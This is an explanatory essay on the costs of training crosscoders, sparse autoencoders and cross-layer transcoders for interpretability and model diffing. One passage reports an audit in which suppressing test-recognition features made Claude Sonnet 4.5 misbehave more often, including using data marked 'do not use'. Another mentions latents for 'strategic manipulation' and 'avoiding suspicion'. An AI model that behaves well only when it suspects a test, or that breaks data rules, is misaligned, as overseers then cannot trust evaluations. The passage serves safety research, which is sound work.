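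If training time grew in proportion to computation, the larger crosscoder would take 16 times as long as the 24-hour run, or 384 GPU-hours. That is two days on eight GPUs if splitting the work adds no overhead. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumes that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, mostly for the hardware, and that operating costs may add 50% to 100%. At those rates, the run would cost between about $440 and $880. The same paper puts the cost of training a leading 2025 language model at $20 million to $100 million. Even if the crosscoder cost 100 times this estimate, that would be a small fraction of the cost of training the language model.

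Processing 100 million tokens with two language models of 405 billion parameters each would take about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations in total, roughly four times as many as training the crosscoder. Running each model only up to its middle layer would halve this.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that 100 million pairs would be enough. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until the SAEs stopped improving and found that the tokens needed grew roughly as $F^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $F^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Four times as many latents would then need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens, and training computation would grow by a factor of 37 to 39 instead of 16. Their results come from SAEs on single models, so applying them to a crosscoder is an extrapolation.

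An expansion factor of 32 might also be too low. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number active per token. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly in larger models. So a crosscoder with the same expansion factor might describe wider models less completely, which would matter most for rare features.

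### What extra layers cost

Each layer added to a crosscoder increases the computation needed to train every latent. For a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, $L$ separate SAEs with $F$ latents in total have $2Fd$ parameters, because each latent reads and writes only one layer. Each latent in a crosscoder reads and writes all $L$ layers, so a crosscoder with $F$ latents has $2FLd$ parameters and needs $L$ times the computation to train on the same text.

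Lindsey and colleagues measured the benefit of this extra computation in their 2024 experiments on an 18-layer model. They varied the number of latents and the length of training to find the best dictionaries for each computing budget. With the same total number of latents as the separate SAEs, the crosscoder had a lower loss but used 18 times the computation per token. To reach the same loss as the SAEs, it needed about twice their computation at large budgets. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the crosscoder needed only about a ninth as many latents, because each one required 18 times the computation.

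The factor of two applies to how well the dictionary describes each layer separately. The crosscoder looked much better when the researchers compared reconstruction error with the number of latents active across the whole model, because a feature that persists across layers takes up one active latent per layer in separate SAEs but only one in the crosscoder. The relevant comparison depends on whether the goal is to study one layer or follow features through the network.

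These experiments were preliminary and used an L1 penalty, and newer results are less favorable. Demou and colleagues compared a BatchTopK crosscoder covering eight layers with single-layer SAEs trained with the same settings. Training eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each took about as much compute as training one crosscoder with 16,384 latents. The crosscoder explained 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 87% for the SAEs, and 97% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 98%. The crosscoder's task was harder because its 64 active latents had to cover all eight layers, while each SAE could use 64 for its own layer.

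Lindsey and colleagues also looked for a design that takes less compute to train. Restricting each latent to a few neighboring layers reduced the computation, but the result was only about as good as a smaller crosscoder that covered every layer and took the same compute to train. A weakly causal crosscoder, whose latents each read only one layer, used compute slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder. However, it needed a dictionary three to four times as large to perform as well, which would mean many more latents to label.

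### What extra models cost

The arithmetic for models is similar, but unrelated models may have less in common than neighboring layers. Suppose each of $N$ equally wide models needs $F$ latents, a share $s$ of which stand for features common to all the models. Separate SAEs need $NF$ latents in total. A crosscoder needs $sF$ shared latents and $N(1-s)F$ exclusive ones, and every latent has weights for all $N$ models. Compared with the separate SAEs, its training computation is

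$$s + N(1-s)$$

times as large. If 80% of the features are common, the factor is 1.2 for two models and 1.6 for four. It falls to 1 only if the models share everything. The benefit is a shorter list of latents. With four models, the crosscoder has 1.6$F$ latents to label instead of 4$F$, so it takes 60% more computation and 60% fewer labels.

This calculation leaves out features that only some of the models share. It assumes that a shared latent works as well as separate ones and that exclusive latents carry useless weights for the other models. Reserving latents for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, makes those weights unnecessary. If the software also left them out of the arithmetic, training the crosscoder would take the same compute as training separate SAEs. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, where only 10% of the latents were reserved, omitting these weights would save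 about 5% of the parameters.

Comparing models two at a time is more expensive than training one crosscoder on all of them. Five models form ten pairs, and if every crosscoder had the same number of latents, the ten would have four times as many parameters in total as the joint one. Researchers would also have ten unrelated lists of latents to label. An advantage of pairs is that a problem with one model can affect only the crosscoders that include it. In a joint crosscoder, one model with unusual activations can interfere with the rest.

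Some training methods need more computation than the basic formula, $6PT$, gives. SharedSAE reconstructs every model's activations from every model's latent strengths, so each of its four decoders runs four times per token, while each encoder runs once. By a dense count, this takes 2.5 times as much computation as $6PT$, and with ten models it would take 5.5 times as much.

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on one GPU and report that it took about four hours. They also report 62 passes through the data at about 11 minutes each, which would take more than 11 hours. The four-hour figure may cover only the last 22 passes, since the job restarted after the 40th. Attaching one of the four original models to a dictionary trained on the other three took 45 to 49 minutes, and attaching Qwen3.5 took 67 minutes. These runs used only eight passes, but they show that adding a small model to an existing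 dictionary takes much less time than training a new one.

### Labelling and checking the latents

Labelling the latents may cost more than all the GPU time. For each experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken sent about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus, or nearly four for every latent in a dictionary. Claude described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to tell ten such passages from ten random ones. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude classified at least 80% of these 20 passages correctly.

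Collecting the activations and training one crosscoder took about 96 GPU-hours. At $10,000 per GPU-year, that is about $110, or up to $220 with operating costs. Assuming a price of one cent per query, labelling would cost $5,000. It would cost less than the GPU time only if each query cost less than a twentieth of a cent.

The number of queries depends on the number of latents, not on the width of the models. At the same rate, the estimated dictionary of 524,288 latents would need about two million queries. The latents change with the random seed, so checking whether a finding is stable can mean paying for labels again.

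Researchers who only want to find differences could label far fewer latents. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the two exclusive partitions contained about 13,100 latents, and labelling only those would have taken around 50,000 queries. With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers could start with the latents that have the most extreme relative decoder norms, but they might miss differences that rank lower.

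Describing a shared dictionary's latents separately for each model takes more descriptions but can make them better. When Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate description of each latent for each of four models, instead of one for all four, the share of descriptions that passed their test of clarity in a given model rose from 10.6% to 21.7%. Writing four times as many descriptions therefore only about doubled the pass rate, and most descriptions still failed.

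Checking what the latents do takes more compute. Scoring one latent for exclusivity requires 66 answers, from three prompts at 11 steering strengths in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken scored samples of latents. Scoring all of the roughly 13,100 latents in the two exclusive partitions of the Llama and Qwen crosscoder would take about 865,000 answers, plus calls to the model that judges them.

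Minder and colleagues' checks also took longer than training. For each crosscoder, latent scaling took 6 hours on an H100, collecting example passages took another 6, and the causal test took 3 hours per model. Training took 10 hours on the slower A100. Reproducing all their experiments would take about 180 GPU-hours, not counting work they left out of the paper.

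## How large these dictionaries have been trained and what lowers the cost

A crosscoder for two very large models should cost far less to train than either model, yet the largest model in any published comparison across model families has about 20 billion parameters. Researchers have trained dictionaries on models up to 50 times that size, but only on one model at a time.

### The largest published runs

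The largest models with a documented dictionary are Chinese models with open weights. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Both SAEs take activations from layer 37, according to Goodfire's hosting page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. One was trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics.

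Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, training the SAE on them, and using its latents to steer the model's written reasoning. It gives neither the number of latents nor a reconstruction score.

Collections that cover every layer exist only for smaller models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has SAEs for all the layers of seven Qwen models. The largest are a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 35 billion. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. It also includes a crosscoder trained on four layers of each model, with up to about a million latents. None of these crosscoders connects two models.

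Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) predict the outputs of feedforward blocks. The largest is still the one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, with 30 million latents across all layers.

| Type | Model | Layers | Latents | Tokens | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1 trillion parameters | 1 | – | 3 billion | 80 GPUs for 6 hours, to collect activations |
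| SAE | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 | 34 million | – | – |
| Separate SAEs | Qwen3.5-27B | All 64 | 81,920 per layer | – | – |
| Crosscoder, one model | Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 1 million | – | – |
| Crosscoder, one family | Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model | 1 per model | 1 million | – | – |
| Crosscoder, two families | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek's 8B model | 1 per model | 131,072 | 100 million pairs | 3 H100s for 24 hours to collect, 1 for 24 hours to train |
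| SharedSAE, four families | Four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 1 per model | 32,768 | 3.9 million matched positions | 1 GPU |
| CLT | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All | 30 million | 16 billion | – |
| CLT | Llama-3.2-1B | All 16 | 1.05 million | 300 million | 8 H100s for 17 hours |

Open models have grown much faster than the models in cross-family comparisons. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, 140 times as many as GPT-OSS-20B. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models.

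Training a dictionary on a large model can be less difficult than the parameter count suggests, though, because the dictionary's size depends on the width of the activations, and a mixture of experts can have many parameters without being wide. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a width of 2,048, the same as Qwen3-1.7B, so a single-layer SAE with the same number of latents would be the same size for both.

### Model diffing on frontier models

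A developer comparing two versions of its own model doesn't have to match tokenizers or find a map between unrelated coordinate systems. Anthropic likens model diffing to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole million-line program.

The best-documented use on a frontier model is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025. Anthropic compared snapshots of the model from different points in training to find features that became more active on *honeypot* prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave. Some of these features were related to recognizing a test, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content".

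When they suppressed these features and ran automated audits, the model behaved unethically more often. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even under suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

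The features explained only a little of the model's ordinary behavior. The researchers gave honeypot prompts to an earlier snapshot of the model and sampled 1,000 responses. Among those that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance.

The audit is good evidence that model diffing can be useful, because it led to a causal test whose result mattered for a safety assessment. It is not evidence about different architectures, because the snapshots came from one training run. The researchers also chose prompts where they already suspected a change.

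The dictionary for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, was also modest in scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model the company's most capable to date. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on it, reports that the SAE covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, in a snapshot from late in training. The SAE's latents included ones for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

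### Why cross-layer transcoders grow so quickly

A dictionary that covers every layer is much more expensive than these single-layer ones, especially if it is a CLT, because each latent needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. In a model with 16 layers, a latent in the first layer needs 16 decoder vectors and one in the last layer needs a single vector. For $L$ layers of width $d$, with $F$ latents per layer, the number of parameters is

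$$P \approx F d \left( L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2} \right)$$

where the first term counts the encoders and the second the decoders. Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers raises the number of decoder matrices from 136 to 528. Separate single-layer transcoders would need only 16 and 32.

*CLT-Forge* reports training a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers and 65,536 latents per layer. By the formula, this CLT has about 20.4 billion parameters, more than 15 times as many as the model itself. Training on 300 million tokens of web text took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. At $10,000 per GPU-year, that costs about $155, or up to $310 with operating costs. On this model and GPT-2, the library's CLTs explained about 70% to 80% of the variance, similar to CLTs trained with unreleased code.

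The compute needed rises steeply for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion training tokens, would take 3,844 H100-hours if the GPUs ran at half their peak speed. The Llama run reached only about a seventh of the assumed speed, counting the arithmetic for every latent. If the Gemma run were equally slow, it would take about 26,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $30,000 to $60,000.

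Memory also becomes a problem. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so a CLT for it, again with 65,536 latents per layer, would have about 720 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it would take 11.5 terabytes of GPU memory, the capacity of 144 H100s, not counting activations. This is probably why McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

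Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs performed as well as single-layer transcoders or better, depending on the measure. Each CLT latent takes more compute to train because of its extra weights, but a CLT makes up for this by needing far fewer latents to reach a given quality.

### Splitting the dictionary across GPUs

The Llama CLT is too large for the usual way of training on eight GPUs, which puts a full copy of the network on each GPU and gives each copy different data. Its weights and optimizer state need about 326 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

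*CLT-Forge* instead gives each GPU an eighth of the latents, which takes about 41 gigabytes. All eight GPUs process the same tokens. Each calculates what its own latents contribute to the reconstruction, and the GPUs must add these contributions together over the network before they can calculate the error and adjust their weights.

In principle, this gives the same dictionary as training on one enormous GPU, but the GPUs have to exchange data over the network. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a CLT sends $L$ times as much data between GPUs as single-layer transcoders do, for the same amount of arithmetic per GPU, because every GPU contributes to the reconstruction of every layer. They suggest instead giving each GPU a slice of the output to reconstruct, so that the GPUs would exchange only the strengths of the few active latents, but they haven't tried it.

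The same split works for a crosscoder on two model families. If the crosscoder uses BatchTopK, the GPUs need one more exchange to compare their latents' strengths and find the largest in the batch.

### Skipping inactive latents

A latent with a strength of zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, but ordinary software still multiplies its decoder vector by zero. *Sparse decoding* produces the same reconstruction by looking up and adding only the decoder vectors of the active latents.

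Skipping inactive latents during training can save more arithmetic when the decoder makes up more of the dictionary. The encoder must still score every latent to find the active ones, but all the other arithmetic, including the encoder's weight updates, can skip the rest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the encoders and decoders are equally large and scoring is a sixth of the arithmetic, so skipping can cut the total at most sixfold. In the 16-layer CLT, scoring is about a twenty-eighth of the arithmetic, so the limit is about 28-fold.

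In practice, the saving is much smaller, because GPUs multiply large blocks of numbers far more efficiently than they look up scattered rows. *CLT-Forge* compares sparse and ordinary decoding on vectors of width 2,048. With 65,536 latents, sparse decoding was faster only when fewer than about 100 were active, or 0.15% of the dictionary. This break-even point rose roughly in proportion to the number of latents. The library therefore starts with ordinary decoding and switches to sparse decoding once few enough latents are active. In the Llama run, the number of active latents had fallen below 100 by a third of the way through.

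If the same proportion holds for crosscoders, the Llama and Qwen crosscoder would gain almost nothing, since 200 of its 131,072 latents are active, which is also 0.15%. Better software could change this. McDougall and colleagues used specialized GPU code for their multi-layer dictionaries and report that computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than to its square. Lindsey and colleagues had predicted that such code might let weakly causal crosscoders use less compute than separate SAEs of the same quality.

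Sparse arithmetic may also remove part of the training signal. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU in their CLTs, and its approximate gradients adjust even some inactive latents. They think leaving out these adjustments might do no harm, but they haven't tested it.

### Collecting and storing activations

Training the Llama CLT required activations from all 16 layers for 300 million tokens. *CLT-Forge* gives their uncompressed size as about 20 terabytes, which matches storing one 16-bit vector per layer for each token.

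Compression reduced the store to about 4 terabytes in two steps. The first, *quantization*, divides the numbers in each layer by a common scale and rounds them to whole numbers that fit in 8 bits instead of 16. The second is general-purpose file compression, which works well when many of the rounded numbers are the same. The paper also gives a maximum reduction of 3.6 times, which would leave 5.6 terabytes, so its two figures don't quite match.

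Quantization loses information, unlike file compression. Suppose the largest number in a layer is 254 and the scale maps it to 127. Each step is then worth 2, so 2.9 becomes 2 and 0.9 becomes 0. The reported reconstruction error is 12.5%, and the paper doesn't compare a dictionary trained on quantized activations with one trained on the originals. In model diffing, rounding could erase a weak feature specific to one model. Outliers like those in Qwen's activations would make the steps larger for every other token.

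Faster software can also reduce the time it takes to run the models. Goodfire's engineers adapted an inference server, a program built to answer many users at once. They ran text that had already been written through Kimi K2 Thinking, so the GPUs could process many tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one. The server copied out the activations while the model kept running. Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups finished 3 billion tokens in about six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The compressed activations from one layer filled about 33 terabytes.

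The drawback is that the engineers had to record which token each activation came from, because an inference server splits long texts and mixes pieces of different texts. A crosscoder for two model families would need the same records to match tokens between the models.

### Giving each latent fewer weights

Researchers can also shrink a crosscoder by building its latents' weights from factors that all layers share, as Demou and colleagues do in the fmxcoder. In the simpler of its two forms, the encoder weight of latent $i$ for coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

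$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}$$

Here $W$ contains $R$ directions that all latents and layers share, $U$ sets how much each latent uses each direction, and $V$ sets the weight of each direction at each layer. The encoder then has $R(d + F + L)$ parameters instead of $FdL$, where $F$ is now the total number of latents. The decoder works the same way.

For Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024, 16,384 latents and eight layers, a standard encoder has 134 million parameters. Demou and colleagues matched that number in their main experiments by setting $R$ to 7,707. In a separate test, they reduced $R$ to 963, which cut the parameters to an eighth. The reconstruction error rose from about 3.2 to 4.5, still below the standard crosscoder's error of about 5. The more flexible form did better in most of the main experiments, but its error rose to 8.3 when it was shrunk.

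The smaller dictionaries were also worse at the classification tasks, and Demou and colleagues don't report whether these dictionaries trained faster. Multiplying activations first by the shared directions and then by the latents' weights would take less than a fifth of the standard encoder's arithmetic when $R$ is 963, but about 40% more than the standard encoder when $R$ is 7,707.

Factorization is promising for crosscoders that cover many layers of one model, because the residual streams at those layers share coordinates. Two unrelated models would need separate sets of directions, and Demou and colleagues tested only single models. Ameisen and colleagues mention a similar untested idea for CLTs. All latents would share one learned map from each layer to the next, so each latent wouldn't need its own decoder vector for every later layer.

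Restricting each latent to a window of neighboring layers is simpler, but Lindsey and colleagues found no clear gain from it. In an 18-layer model, a latent with a three-layer window has a sixth as many weights as one that covers all 18 layers, but a feature that spans nine layers then needs at least three latents. Windows also don't help when a crosscoder reads only one layer from each model, which is the usual setup for comparing model families.

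McDougall and colleagues kept their crosscoder manageable to train by using only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. As a result, it can't show when a feature appears or changes between those layers.

### Starting from a trained dictionary

Training can also start from an existing dictionary. Transferring a smaller model's SAE, for example, saves computation if that SAE already exists.

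McDougall and colleagues built their crosscoders and CLTs from single-layer SAEs. They had trained these SAEs with the *Matryoshka* technique, which makes the first latents in the list usable as a smaller dictionary, and they took the first latents from each layer's SAE. A feature that persists through several layers appears in several SAEs, so they compared each chosen latent's decoder vector with the encoder vectors in later layers and excluded the closest matches. They allowed many latents to be active per token at first and lowered the number over 50,000 training steps.

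Initializing a crosscoder from a single-layer dictionary shortened training because single-layer dictionaries are easier to train in parallel. The crosscoder's decoder vectors still pointed in fairly similar directions at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations to what the crosscoder needed. It could also mean that training stayed near its starting point and missed features that only a randomly initialized crosscoder would find. Comparing the two could help separate these explanations.

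Attaching a model from a new family to SharedSAE's frozen dictionary saves the most work, because the existing labels still apply. But, as with a concept atlas, the dictionary gains no latents for features that only the new model has. Ognev and colleagues have so far tried this method only on models with one to two billion parameters.

### What limits larger comparisons

Computation is probably not the main obstacle to training a crosscoder on two of the largest open models. At Goodfire's speed, eight GPUs would take about two hours to collect 100 million activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. Two such models would need about 32 GPU-hours, less than half of what researchers used to collect activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Training the crosscoder might take a few hundred more GPU-hours, or several times that if a larger dictionary needed more text. A well-funded academic group could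 afford this, though it would need the engineering skills to run the models efficiently.

Storage isn't the obstacle when training on one layer per model, since 100 million pairs of activations take up a few terabytes. It matters much more for collections that cover every layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. For cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), computation and GPU memory are also limits because of the number of decoder weights.

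Training a crosscoder on closed models requires their developers' cooperation, so nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could train one on Claude and GPT unless both companies agreed to help. Models with open weights can still be difficult to run. Goodfire published databases of the text that most strongly activates each DeepSeek R1 latent because most independent researchers would struggle to run the model themselves.

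For open models, interpreting the latents looks like the tightest limit. The 64 SAEs in one Qwen3.5-27B set contain 5.2 million latents. Labelling and testing the latents in the Llama and Qwen crosscoder took nearly four queries per latent. At that rate, the Qwen3.5-27B set would need about 20 million queries, which would cost $200,000 at one cent each. A crosscoder with one layer per model has far fewer latents, but someone still has to find the few that matter.

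Doubts about the value of the results may hold back larger runs as much as the expense does. The team behind the Gemma dictionaries wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs. McDougall and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. Without one, it is hard to know whether a larger crosscoder would find real differences better or only produce more latents to check.
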